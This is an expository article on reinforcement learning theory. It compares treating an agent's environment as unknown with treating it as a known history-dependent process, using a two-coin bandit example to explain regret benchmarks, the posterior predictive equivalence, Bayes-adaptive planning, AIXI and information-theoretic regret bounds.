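# Unknown and Known Environments in the Theory of Learning Agents

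## Agents, environments and regret

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents which learn from the results of their actions to collect more reward. An agent is anything that chooses actions over time, such as a robot controller or a gambler playing slot machines. Proving theorems about agents requires a description of their environment, and two descriptions are common. One treats the environment as an unknown quantity that the agent gradually identifies. The other treats it as a single known random process whose next output may depend on everything that has happened so far. Most theorems about how quickly agents learn start from an unknown environment, while some recent formulations of continual learning, in which the best agents never settle on a fixed way of behaving, start from a known one.

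### The interaction loop

Time runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $A_t$, and the environment returns an observation $O_{t+1}$. The history $H_t$ is the sequence of actions and observations up to step $t$, so $H_2 = (A_0, O_1, A_1, O_2)$. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) defines an environment by a set of possible actions, a set of possible observations, and a rule $\rho$ that gives the probability $\rho(o \mid h, a)$ of each next observation $o$, given the history $h$ and the latest action $a$. An agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ of each action $a$, given the history $h$.

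A policy in this sense includes the agent's learning. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a neural network that predicts tomorrow's electricity price while a training procedure keeps updating it. Together, the network and the training procedure map each possible history to a distribution over predictions. That mapping is the policy, and it stays the same as the history grows. Other authors use the word more narrowly. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, the learning algorithm generates a new policy $\pi_t$ at every step.

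The rule $\rho$ may depend on the history in any way. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a tutorial that prepares readers for a newer theory of learning under uncertainty, gives the example of a bird that steps on levers to get seeds. One lever could always give seeds unless the bird stepped on it last time, in which case it gives them with probability 1/2. Much of the literature assumes a simpler environment, a Markov decision process, in which the agent sees a state and the probabilities of what comes next depend only on that state and the action. The tutorial proves that any environment fits this form if the entire history is treated as the state, but then no state ever recurs. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, points out that an agent can therefore never go back to an earlier history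 and try something else there.

### Two coins

The designer expresses what they want through a reward function $r(H_t, A_t, O_{t+1})$, which assigns a number $R_{t+1}$ to each step. The running example, based on one in Kumar and colleagues, has two coins with biases $p_1$ and $p_2$, which are their probabilities of landing heads. At each step the agent chooses one coin to toss, sees only that coin's result, and receives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

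Suppose that the agent starts out ignorant of both biases, and that each could be anything between 0 and 1 with equal plausibility, independently of the other. A blind choice of coin then earns 1/2 per toss on average. Someone who knew both biases would always toss the better coin. The chance that both biases lie below $x$ is $x^2$, so the larger of the two has density $2x$ and mean

$$\int_0^1 x \cdot 2x \, dx = \frac{2}{3}.$$

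Full knowledge of the coins therefore adds 1/6 of a head per toss on average. Without that knowledge, the agent can still gain part of this by its second toss. Suppose it tosses coin 1 once, then stays after heads and switches after tails. One head raises its estimate for coin 1 from 1/2 to 2/3, so its second toss lands heads with probability $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac{7}{12}$.

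For agents that run indefinitely, Kumar and colleagues score a policy by its average reward,

$$\bar r_\pi = \liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_1 + R_2 + \cdots + R_T]}{T}.$$

The definition uses the lower limit because a running average need not converge. If rewards of 1 and 0 alternate in blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the average keeps swinging between about 2/3 and about 1/3, and its lower limit is 1/3. Many authors instead use discounting, which multiplies each later reward by a further factor below 1. Average reward depends only on the long run, so it doesn't reflect how quickly an agent learns. With biases of 0.7 and 0.4, an agent that tosses the worse coin 10,000 times and then switches for good misses out on about 3,000 heads, but its average reward is still 0.7.

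### Four models of the same coins

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces bandit problems back to Thompson, who asked in 1933 which of several treatments a doctor should give the next patient. The name "bandit" comes from slang for a slot machine, and each option is called an "arm". Theorists have since modelled these problems in several ways, with different assumptions about what is random.

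In Robbins's 1952 formulation, each coin has a fixed bias that the agent does not know. The formulation assigns no probabilities to the biases, so an agent has a separate score for every pair $(p_1, p_2)$, and the usual aim is a guarantee that holds for all pairs. An agent that always tosses coin 1 loses nothing when the biases are 0.7 and 0.4, but it loses a full head at every toss when they are 0 and 1, and this is its worst-case loss. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) notes in its account of the two-armed case that an algorithm with a good worst-case guarantee does not need a prior.

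A Bayesian draws the biases from a prior distribution, such as the uniform one above, and averages the score over it. A guarantee that holds for every pair of biases also holds on average, as the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) notes when it sets up the Bayesian version. However, a guarantee on the average may fail for some pairs. For example, under the uniform prior, the agent that always tosses coin 1 loses 1/6 per toss on average but 1 per toss in the worst case.

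It is also possible to leave the biases out and describe only the tosses. If a coin has landed heads $h$ times in $n$ tosses, the known rule is that its next toss lands heads with probability

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

The rule assigns heads a probability of 1/2 for an untossed coin and 3/5 for a coin with two heads and one tail. It is a fixed function of the history, and no observer could distinguish the tosses it produces from those of coins with uniformly random biases. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi similarly describe the Bayesian problem as a special case of bandits whose state changes with known probabilities. A coin's state is then its record so far, and finding the best policy is a computational problem. But the environment is "known" only in a weak sense, because nobody can typically write $\rho$ down in a real application, as Kumar and colleagues concede.

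Finally, the environment can be defined without probability. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a rigged casino whose owner sets the payoff of every machine at every step, possibly out of malice. If an agent chooses between two coins by a deterministic rule, the owner can predict each choice, make that coin land tails and make the other land heads. The agent then earns nothing, while at least one of the coins would have paid on half the tosses or more. Agents for this setting therefore have to randomise. The usual benchmark is the best single coin in hindsight, but it becomes ambiguous if the owner reacts to the agent's choices, because an agent that had always chosen coin 1 would have faced different payoffs.

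### Whose uncertainty the probabilities express

An agent that knows a coin's bias is 0.7 is still uncertain about the next toss. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) call this aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when one knows $\rho$. Uncertainty about the bias is epistemic, and learning is the process of reducing it. In their framework, the prior reflects the epistemic uncertainty of the agent's designer.

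Kumar and colleagues go further and read every probability in the model as the designer's, including the probability of the agent's own next action. When their rule assigns a 1/2 chance of heads to a coin that has not been tossed, that number combines the designer's uncertainty about the coin's bias with the randomness of the toss. This reading is useful in practice because it also applies to agents that hold no beliefs. A designer can ask how well a neural network under training will do on average over the environments it might face, even if the network contains nothing like a prior.

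The literature does not interpret the prior uniformly. *Prior-dependent analysis of posterior sampling reinforcement learning with function approximation* (2024) treats the unknown dynamics as a random variable "in the agent's mind", while textbook bandit problems often begin with a draw from the prior, as if the coin had actually been chosen at random. Both readings give the same calculations if the prior is the same, but they differ on what a wrong prior means. Only a prior that represents beliefs can be wrong because the designer is mistaken about the coin.

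### Regret and its benchmark

Regret is the shortfall in reward against a stated benchmark policy. If $\bar r_{\pi,T}$ is the agent's expected mean reward over the first $T$ steps and $\bar r_{*,T}$ is the benchmark's, then

$$\text{per-step regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\bar r_{*,T} - \bar r_{\pi,T}\right],$$

where the outer expectation averages over whatever the benchmark knows and the agent does not. Many authors report the total instead, which is $T$ times as large. Regret vanishes if the upper limit of the per-step figure is at most zero as $T$ grows. An agent whose total regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ has vanishing regret: after 10,000 steps it has lost about 100 units, or 0.01 per step. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) treats this property, a total that grows more slowly than $T$, as what separates a reasonable learning procedure from an arbitrary policy.

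The benchmark policy usually has information that no agent could have at the start. *Deciding What to Learn* (2021) calls such a policy "inadmissible" because its actions depend on the environment itself as well as on the history. The analyst chooses how much extra information to give the benchmark, and the regret depends on that choice. The table compares two agents under uniform priors. One always tosses coin 1. The other tosses each coin at scheduled times that become increasingly rare, and otherwise tosses the coin with the better record, so that in the long run its average reward matches that of the better coin.

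| Benchmark | Its reward per toss | Regret of always tossing coin 1 | Long-run regret of the learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses coin 1 forever | 1/2 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Knows both biases | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Foresees how both coins would land each time | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 |

The definition uses "at most zero" because an agent can outperform a weak benchmark, as in the negative entry. No agent's regret vanishes against a benchmark that predicts every toss correctly, because the history contains no information about how the next toss will land.

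Kumar and colleagues make this choice explicit with a learning target, the random variable that an analyst treats as what the agent is learning. In one of their examples, an agent sees a stream of zeros and ones governed by a hidden number $\theta$ and gives a probability for each next digit. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the digit that came up. The agent makes optimal use of the history. Its regret vanishes when the learning target is $\theta$, which means the benchmark is given $\theta$ as well as the history. If the target is empty, the benchmark has only the agent's information, and regret is zero from the first step. If the target is the entire sequence, including future digits, regret never vanishes. The agent behaves identically in all three cases, so a statement that regret vanishes is informative only if the benchmark performs well and the agent could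 feasibly learn the information the benchmark uses.

Regret also depends on whether the benchmark is the option that is best in expectation or the one that did best in hindsight. Given two fair coins, no agent does worse in expectation than either coin. But over 100 tosses of each, one coin will usually come out ahead by luck, and a benchmark that picks that coin in hindsight beats every agent by about 2.8 heads on average. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the first comparison "pseudo-regret" and the second "expected regret". Analysts can also restrict the benchmark to a class of policies, as *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) does, which makes low regret easier to reach but less impressive if the policies in the class are poor.

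### Measuring what there is to learn

Some bounds on regret depend on how much an agent has to find out, and three quantities from information theory measure this.

The entropy of a random variable, $\mathbb{H}(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$, is roughly the number of bits it takes on average to record its value. A toss of a fair coin has 1 bit, and a toss of a coin with a known bias of 0.9 has 0.47. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is 0.69 nats.)

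Mutual information, $\mathbb{I}(X;Y) = \mathbb{H}(X) - \mathbb{H}(X \mid Y)$, is the average amount by which seeing $Y$ reduces the entropy of $X$. If the prior over a coin's bias is uniform, the first toss gives about 0.28 bits of information about the bias. Lu and colleagues point out that an environment with continuous parameters typically has infinite entropy. The coins are an example, since learning a bias exactly would take infinitely many bits and each toss gives at most one.

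The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $d_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, is the expected extra log loss from predicting with $Q$ when $P$ is right. The order of the two distributions matters: treating the coin with bias 0.9 as fair adds 0.53 bits of loss per toss, while treating a fair coin as having bias 0.9 adds 0.74.

These ideas are easiest to apply when the agent is uncertain about a bias and is compared with a benchmark computed from that bias. The rule $(h+1)/(n+2)$ does not involve a bias. It fixes the probability of every sequence of tosses in advance, so a designer who uses it has no unknown quantity for the agent to identify. The coins land exactly as they did before, which raises the question of what changes when the designer describes them as known.

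## Two descriptions of the same environment

Nothing changes for an agent that chooses its actions from the history alone. Kumar and colleagues support this with a short argument that works for any environment with a prior.

### Averaging out the unknown

A designer who models the environment as unknown has to supply a prior over some unknown quantity $\theta$ and a likelihood, which is a rule $\rho_\theta$ giving the probability of each next observation for a given $\theta$. For the two coins, $\theta$ is the pair of biases, and $\rho_\theta$ gives heads probability $p_a$ whenever the agent tosses coin $a$, whatever the history. Since $\theta$ is random, so is $\rho_\theta$. Kumar and colleagues turn this pair of ingredients into one known rule by averaging $\rho_\theta$ over the posterior, the distribution of $\theta$ given the history:

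$$\rho(o \mid h, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\rho_\theta(o \mid h, a) \mid H_t = h, A_t = a\right].$$

The result is the posterior predictive distribution, the probability of the next observation after averaging over the remaining uncertainty about $\theta$. It depends only on the history and the action.

To see why the averaged rule produces the same histories, let $w(h_T)$ be the probability that the environment returns the observations in $h_T$ if the agent takes the actions in $h_T$. With a prior $P$ over $\theta$,

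$$w(h_T) = \int \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \rho_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) \, P(d\theta).$$

By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of $\theta$ after $h_t$ is its prior weight times the first $t$ factors of this product, divided by $w(h_t)$. Averaging the next factor with those weights gives

$$\rho(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \frac{w(h_{t+1})}{w(h_t)}.$$

When we multiply these ratios from the first step to the last, each numerator cancels the next denominator and only $w(h_T)$ remains. The full probability of a history also includes the agent's choice probabilities $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$. These don't depend on $\theta$, so they contribute the same factor under both descriptions. Every finite history therefore has the same probability under both descriptions, for every policy.

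One coin with a uniform prior is enough to check the arithmetic. The sequence heads, heads, tails has probability $p^2(1-p)$ if the bias is $p$, and integrating over the bias gives

$$\int_0^1 p^2(1-p)\,dp = \frac13 - \frac14 = \frac1{12}.$$

The known rule $(h+1)/(n+2)$ gives heads probability 1/2 on the first toss and 2/3 after one head. After two heads it gives heads 3/4 and so tails 1/4. The product is

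$$\frac12 \times \frac23 \times \frac14 = \frac1{12}.$$

### Learning without a hidden bias

If a coin's bias is 0.7, its tosses are independent. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing from a head, and the chance of another head stays 0.7. If we instead average over a uniform distribution of biases, the tosses become dependent. A first head raises the chance of a second from 1/2 to 2/3, and the correlation between any two tosses is 1/3. An agent exploits this dependence when it learns.

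The equivalence requires averaging again at every step, over the posterior at that step. If we averaged only once, at the start, every toss would land heads with probability 1/2 regardless of the past. The sequence heads, heads, tails would then have probability 1/8, and an agent would have no reason to prefer one coin to another.

Pólya's urn shows that the known description can also be taken literally. The urn starts with one ball marked heads and one marked tails. At each step someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back with a new ball of the same mark. After $h$ heads in $n$ draws, the urn holds $h+1$ heads among $n+2$ balls, so the draws follow exactly the rule for the coin. Everyone can see what the urn contains, so there is no hidden bias. But a gambler choosing between two such urns faces the same problem as one choosing between two coins with uniformly random biases, and should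 play the same way. The share of heads in each urn settles to a limit, and over many urns these limits spread evenly between 0 and 1.

### Many random descriptions of one process

Kumar and colleagues also give a converse. Start from a known rule $\rho$ and pick any random variable $\chi$. Then define a random rule as the probability of the next observation given $\chi$ as well as the history and action:

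$$\tilde\rho(o \mid H_t, A_t) = \mathbb{P}(O_{t+1} = o \mid \chi, H_t, A_t).$$

Averaging $\tilde\rho$ over the conditional distribution of $\chi$ given the history recovers $\rho$. Since this works for any choice of $\chi$, one known rule corresponds to many random ones. The table lists four of them for the coin with a uniform prior.

| Random variable $\chi$ | Chance of heads on the first toss, given $\chi$ | Chance of heads after one head, given $\chi$ |
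|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| The bias $p$ | $p$ | $p$ |
| The number $k$ of heads in the first ten tosses | $k/10$ | $(k-1)/9$ |
| The result of every toss | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

The row with $k$ amounts to drawing all ten balls from a bag without putting them back, where the number of balls marked heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. For the first ten tosses, the bag gives every sequence the same probability as the coin and the urn do. For example, heads, heads, tails again has probability 1/12.

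The split into prior and likelihood is therefore not unique, although the posterior predictive distribution is. This matters when an analyst bases a benchmark on a particular split. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) describes a bandit whose first arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. The second arm's probability of giving 1 is reset at random to 0 or 1 before every step. Since each reset is independent of the past, the arm's rewards are indistinguishable from tosses of a fair coin. One analyst could therefore say that the arm's reward distribution keeps changing, and another that it never changes, while describing the same bandit.

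The best agent always plays the first arm and earns 0.8 per step. If the benchmark is based on the second arm's jumping bias, it earns 1 on half of the steps and 0.8 on the rest, so the best agent has a regret of 0.1 per step. The same agent has no regret if the analyst describes the second arm as a fair coin, because the benchmark then also earns 0.8. Liu and colleagues respond by defining non-stationarity in terms of the rewards alone, so that two bandits which agents cannot tell apart are always classified the same way.

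### When one split is natural

Some processes do single out one split. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering any finite initial stretch leaves its probability unchanged. The urn has this property because the probability of a sequence depends only on how many heads and tails it contains. For example, heads, tails, heads has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, which is again 1/12. By de Finetti's theorem, the observations in any infinite exchangeable sequence are independent and identically distributed given some random variable. For binary observations, this variable is the long-run share of ones, and the process determines its distribution. Someone who had seen only the urn description could therefore derive the uniformly random bias.

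The sequence has to be infinite, because a finite exchangeable sequence may not be equivalent to independent draws with a random bias. For example, if we draw both balls, one at a time, from a bag containing one red and one black ball, the orders red-black and black-red each have probability 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable. But no random bias could produce these draws, because independent draws with any given bias have some chance of producing the same colour twice.

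In supervised learning, an agent learns to predict labels from inputs. Kumar and colleagues use de Finetti's theorem to explain why this normally starts from a prior and a likelihood. Supervised learning usually assumes that the order of the input-label pairs doesn't matter. Under that assumption, the theorem implies that a latent quantity exists, and if the distribution of inputs is known, this quantity can be taken to be the unknown function from inputs to label probabilities.

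In a Markov decision process the order of observations matters, since the next state depends on the current one. An appendix to the monograph therefore uses a weaker condition, extending a 1980 result by Diaconis and Freedman. It requires that $w(h) = w(h')$ whenever the histories $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent, meaning that they start in the same state and contain the same transitions (state, action, next state) the same number of times. Since $w$ does not include the agent's choice probabilities, the condition concerns only the environment.

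Suppose a robot with a single action moves between a left room and a right room. The paths left-left-right-left and left-right-left-left contain the same three transitions in a different order, so they are equally likely under any fixed set of transition probabilities. They are also equally likely if that set is chosen at random before the robot starts. If the door between the rooms tended to jam later in the day, the path that crosses later would be less likely, and no prior over Markov decision processes on these two states would match those probabilities.

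The theorem covers environments in which an agent acting uniformly at random returns to its first observed state infinitely often. Such an environment is a mixture of Markov decision processes exactly when the condition holds, and the unknown transition probabilities are then the natural thing to learn. The theorem doesn't cover environments in which random actions can lead somewhere with no way back, although these may still be mixtures of Markov decision processes.

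Many environments fail the test. Kumar and colleagues modify the coin example so that before each toss, with some fixed probability, the coin is replaced by one with a newly drawn bias. If that probability is 1/2 and biases are uniform, heads, heads, tails has probability 11/96, while heads, tails, heads has probability 9/96. The order now matters because a recent toss is more likely than an earlier one to have come from the current coin. An analyst can still treat the whole sequence of biases as the unknown, but each replacement adds a new bias to learn. The agent never learns everything it needs, because knowing any one bias eventually becomes useless.

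### Beliefs as part of the state

The known description is much older than the literature on continual learning. For an unknown Markov decision process, researchers usually call it a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, and *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) refers readers to Martin (1967) and Duff (2002) for the details. The construction enlarges the state. Alongside the ordinary state $s$, the new state includes the history $h$, or equivalently the agent's posterior belief about the transition probabilities. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes the probability of moving from $(s,h)$ to $s'$ after action $a$, with the history growing accordingly, as

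$$\int_T T(s,a,s') \, P(T \mid h) \, dT,$$

where $T$ is the unknown transition function. This is the posterior predictive distribution again.

The agent has seen the whole history, so it knows exactly which enlarged state it is in. It cannot predict the next transition, but the enlarged process gives the probabilities. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) can therefore mislead when it describes enlarging the state as turning uncertainty about the dynamics into uncertainty about the current state.

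Because the enlarged process is an ordinary Markov decision process with known probabilities, standard planning equations apply to it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the value of a state $s$ with belief $b$ as

$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b,a) \, V^*(s',b') \Big),$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $b'$ is the belief after observing the move to $s'$. A policy that attains this maximum is also the best possible policy for the unknown environment under the prior, as *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out.

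A small case shows how exploration comes out of this equation. Suppose coin 1 has a uniformly random bias, coin 2 is known to have a bias of 0.55, and the agent has two tosses with no discounting. Tossing coin 2 twice earns 1.10 heads on average. Tossing coin 1 first earns 1/2 on that toss. After a head the agent stays with coin 1, which now has a 2/3 chance, and after a tail it switches to coin 2, for a total of

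$$\frac12 + \frac12 \cdot \frac23 + \frac12 \cdot 0.55 \approx 1.108.$$

The agent should therefore start with the coin that looks worse. With only one toss left, it should pick coin 2. This behaviour follows from maximising expected reward in a process whose probabilities are all known, without an added curiosity bonus.

Using beliefs instead of raw histories also greatly reduces computation. With two coins and 100 tosses there are about $10^{60}$ possible histories, but only 176,851 possible combinations of head and tail counts for the two coins, and those counts determine the posterior. The reduction shrinks as the number of unknowns grows. A process with 10 states and 2 actions has 200 transition counts to track, compared with four for the two coins. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, notes that planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation unless there are few unknown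 parameters, and the 2024 overview calls the exact solution intractable.

### Hutter's two agents

Marcus Hutter developed the same idea without assuming states at all. In his work the environment may depend on the entire history, as it does in the monograph. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, starts with an agent for a known environment, which he calls AIμ. Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution over deterministic environments $q$, each of which fixes the response to every possible sequence of actions. If $V^{pq}$ is the total reward that policy $p$ collects in $q$ over a finite lifetime, AIμ follows the policy that maximises

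$$\sum_q \mu(q) \, V^{pq}.$$

Hutter notes that $\mu$ can describe either an environment that itself behaves randomly or our partial information about which deterministic environment we face. He also allows for combinations of the two. The mathematics is the same in every case, which is an early form of the equivalence. In the coin example, each $q$ is a complete list of how both coins would land at every step, so all of the uncertainty is in the distribution over lists.

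AIμ is of little use to someone who doesn't know $\mu$. Hutter's proposal, which goes back to *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* in 2000, is to replace $\mu$ with a weighted mixture $\xi$ of a very large class of environments:

$$\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu \, \nu.$$

The resulting agent is AIXI. The class contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program can approximate ever more closely from below, and each environment $\nu$ has a positive weight $w_\nu$. As evidence arrives, the weights shift towards the environments that predicted it well. A mixture of two coins works the same way. If the coins land heads with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4 and have equal weight, the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.55. One head raises the weight on the first coin from 0.50 to 0.64 and the probability of another head to 0.59.

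AIXI is thus an agent for an unknown environment that plans as if it faced one known environment, $\xi$. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) uses the name AINU for an agent that is optimal for a given member $\nu$ of the class. Since $\xi$ is itself a member, AIXI is a special case of AINU. However, AIXI is not a special case of AIμ, which requires a proper probability distribution. Some programs in the class may stop producing output, so the probabilities that $\xi$ gives to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. The cancellation argument still holds, but $\xi$ is not a known environment in the strict sense.

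Hutter needs both $\xi$ and $\mu$ because AIXI plans with $\xi$, while he assesses it by the reward it would earn in the true environment $\mu$. Averaging environments into $\xi$ gives the agent a single process to plan in, but it does not determine how well the agent will do in any one of them.

### What the equivalence preserves

Rewards are a function of the history, so the equivalence preserves every quantity that depends only on how likely each history is. These quantities include the mean and variance of total reward and the average reward $\bar r_\pi$. A designer who wants the best policy under a particular prior gets the same answer from either description.

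Worst-case guarantees are different because they refer to the individual environments that the average merges. Under the uniform prior, an agent that always tosses coin 1 and an agent that picks a coin at random before every toss both earn 1/2 per toss on average. In the worst case, the first agent loses a full head per toss, while the random agent never loses more than half a head. Expected reward under the known rule gives no reason to prefer the random agent. *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits* (2020) studies regret averaged over a prior. It acknowledges that this is a weaker measure than worst-case regret, but argues that average performance over many users or sessions is often what matters in practice.

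The known rule also depends on the prior. Suppose one designer has a uniform prior over a coin's bias, and a second thinks the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Both give heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss. If it lands heads, the first designer gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, and the second gives it a probability of 1. A designer who can't choose between these priors has two known rules. A designer who doesn't assign probabilities to the biases, as in Robbins's formulation, can't average over them to get a known rule.

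The equivalence also depends on the proof's assumption that the choice probabilities $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ are independent of $\theta$. This means that an action can't carry information about $\theta$ beyond what the history already contains. Liu and colleagues include a similar condition in their definition of a policy, requiring each action to be independent of all rewards given the history. An agent that acts only on its history and its own random numbers satisfies it.

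Records of other people's decisions may not give a correct estimate of $\rho$. Suppose that an insider who knows both biases always tosses the better coin, and an observer records only the choices and results. The first recorded toss lands heads with probability 2/3, the average bias of the better coin. An agent that picks coin 1 without inside knowledge gets heads with probability 1/2. A designer who estimated $\rho$ from the insider's records would assign coin 1 a 2/3 chance of heads on the first toss, even though part of that chance came from how the insider chose. The same problem arises when a doctor chooses treatments based on symptoms that aren't recorded in the file.

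### Rules that nobody can write down

It may seem odd to call an environment "known" if nobody can write down its rule. The designer of a household robot, for example, has no formula for the probability of the next camera image given everything the robot has seen and done.

Part of the answer is that the unknown description has the same problem. A prior and a likelihood determine the posterior predictive distribution, so anyone who could write them down would already have specified the known rule, even if they couldn't compute it. Nobody has a prior over households from which to derive camera images either. In both cases the theorist assumes that the relevant probabilities exist and reasons about what follows. "Known" means that the theorist treats $\rho$ as one fixed function, whether or not the agent has access to it.

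A rule can also be specified exactly and still be unusable, as in the extreme case of AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) observes that every quantity in the expression for AIXI's actions is known, but a computer can only approach the right action in the limit and cannot tell when it has reached it. Hutter's modified version, which limits the agent to programs of length $l$ and running time $t$, has a computation time of order $t \cdot 2^l$, so allowing programs to be ten bits longer multiplies that time by about a thousand.

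The objection is stronger against algorithms that take $\rho$ as an input, since a planner cannot use a rule that nobody has. It also favours worst-case formulations such as Robbins's, which assume less than either description compared here.

### How the monograph changed its account

Kumar and colleagues changed how they present the issue between the second version of their monograph, in 2023, and the revision published in August 2025. In a subsection of the 2023 version, they explain why they treat the environment as known. They argue that a known rule is general, because any random environment reduces to one, and minimal, because it doesn't require choosing a $\chi$. They add that environments of interest to continual learning tend to have no obvious fixed quantity to learn about, so a random description would lack the usual benefits for analysis.

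The revision instead introduces two equivalent ways to characterise an environment. One starts from a prior and a likelihood, and the other uses only the posterior predictive distribution. The revision still builds its general framework on the single rule $\rho$, again because it is minimal, but no longer presents this as a dispute over whether the environment is known. It replaces the 2023 version's discussion of learning about an unknown environment with a discussion of how to choose a learning target.

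The mathematics is the same in both versions, and the revision is easier to defend. The 2023 version argues that a known environment is no longer a random variable and so can't be what the agent learns about. That is true of $\rho$ itself, but by the paper's own converse, an analyst can introduce a $\chi$ whenever one would help. Whether a useful $\chi$ exists depends on the process. Two coins with fixed biases have one even if the designer describes them with the rule $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If the coins are constantly replaced, describing them as unknown does not create a $\chi$ that an agent could finish learning.

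## What can be proved when the environment is unknown

When an environment contains something that an agent can finish learning, such as the fixed biases of two coins, a theorist can bound how much reward the agent loses while learning it. The bounds are strongest for agents that only make predictions, because their predictions don't affect what they see next. The bounds are weaker when the agent's actions determine what it observes, and weaker still when a poor action can leave it in a worse position.

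### Targets and target policies

To get a benchmark for regret from a learning target $\chi$, Kumar and colleagues pair it with a target policy, a rule that assigns a policy $\tilde\pi_\chi$ to each possible value of $\chi$. The rule is needed because the target alone does not determine how the benchmark uses the information. If $\chi$ is the pair of coin biases, the obvious target policy tosses whichever coin has the larger bias.

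They list three properties that make a pair of $\chi$ and a target policy useful. First, an agent that knew $\chi$ could carry out the target policy with little computation. Second, the target policy earns as much reward as the designer hopes for. Third, an agent can learn enough about $\chi$ in reasonable time to do about as well as the target policy.

Targets that lack one of these properties are easy to find. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but nobody can compute it from the rules. The instruction "always toss coin 1" is effortless to learn and follow but earns little. An agent that knew the results of all future tosses could choose an excellent policy, but no agent can learn them in advance.

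Different targets can also support the same policy. Someone who knows only which coin is better can toss it every time, just like someone who knows both biases. The identity of the better coin carries 1 bit of information, while the exact biases carry infinitely many. An analyst who picks the target with less information can often prove a better bound for the same agent.

### Prediction costs what it teaches

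Suppose that an agent sees a sequence of labels $Y_1, Y_2, \ldots$ and gives a probability to each possible label before it appears. As in the earlier example with a hidden $\theta$, its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that came up. The best possible agent predicts with $\mathbb{P}(Y_{t+1} \mid H_t)$, and the benchmark predicts with $\mathbb{P}(Y_{t+1} \mid \chi, H_t)$. The benchmark's expected advantage at step $t$ is

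$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{\mathbb{P}(Y_{t+1} \mid \chi, H_t)}{\mathbb{P}(Y_{t+1} \mid H_t)}\right] = \mathbb{I}(\chi; Y_{t+1} \mid H_t),$$

which is the information that the next label adds to what the agent already has about $\chi$. By the chain rule for mutual information, these contributions add up to the information in the whole sequence:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{I}(\chi; Y_{t+1} \mid H_t) = \mathbb{I}(\chi; Y_1, \ldots, Y_T) = \mathbb{H}(\chi) - \mathbb{H}(\chi \mid Y_1, \ldots, Y_T) \le \mathbb{H}(\chi).$$

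Dividing by $T$ gives the bound

$$\text{per-step regret}(T) \le \frac{\mathbb{H}(\chi)}{T}.$$

The equality is more informative than the bound because it shows that the agent's total loss relative to the benchmark is exactly the information it has gained about $\chi$. For example, suppose a coin's bias is 0.7 or 0.4 with equal probability. The target $\chi$ is the bias, which has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. The first toss provides 0.046 nats of information about the bias, so the agent's regret on that toss is 0.046 nats. Its total regret never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many tosses it predicts.

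This result describes the best possible agent, which has the right prior and computes its predictions perfectly. Kumar and colleagues present it as showing what is possible. A neural network that learns from the same labels will usually lose more.

### Targets that take infinitely many bits

The entropy bound is useless for a coin whose bias could be any number between 0 and 1, because the bias then has infinite entropy. But an approximate value of the bias is enough to predict tosses well. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies approximate descriptions, measures how much information such an approximation requires.

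Let $\tilde\chi$ be an approximation to $\chi$, for example a rounded or noisy copy. Call it good to within $\epsilon$ if predictions based on $\tilde\chi$ lose at most $\epsilon$ nats per step compared with predictions based on $\chi$. The rate $\mathbb{H}_\epsilon(\chi)$ is the smallest value of $\mathbb{I}(\chi; \tilde\chi)$ over all approximations that are good to within $\epsilon$. Kumar and colleagues use it to bound the regret of the best possible agent from both sides:

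$$\sup_{\epsilon > 0} \min\left(\frac{\mathbb{H}_\epsilon(\chi)}{T}, \epsilon\right) \le \text{per-step regret}(T) \le \inf_{\epsilon \ge 0}\left(\frac{\mathbb{H}_\epsilon(\chi)}{T} + \epsilon\right).$$

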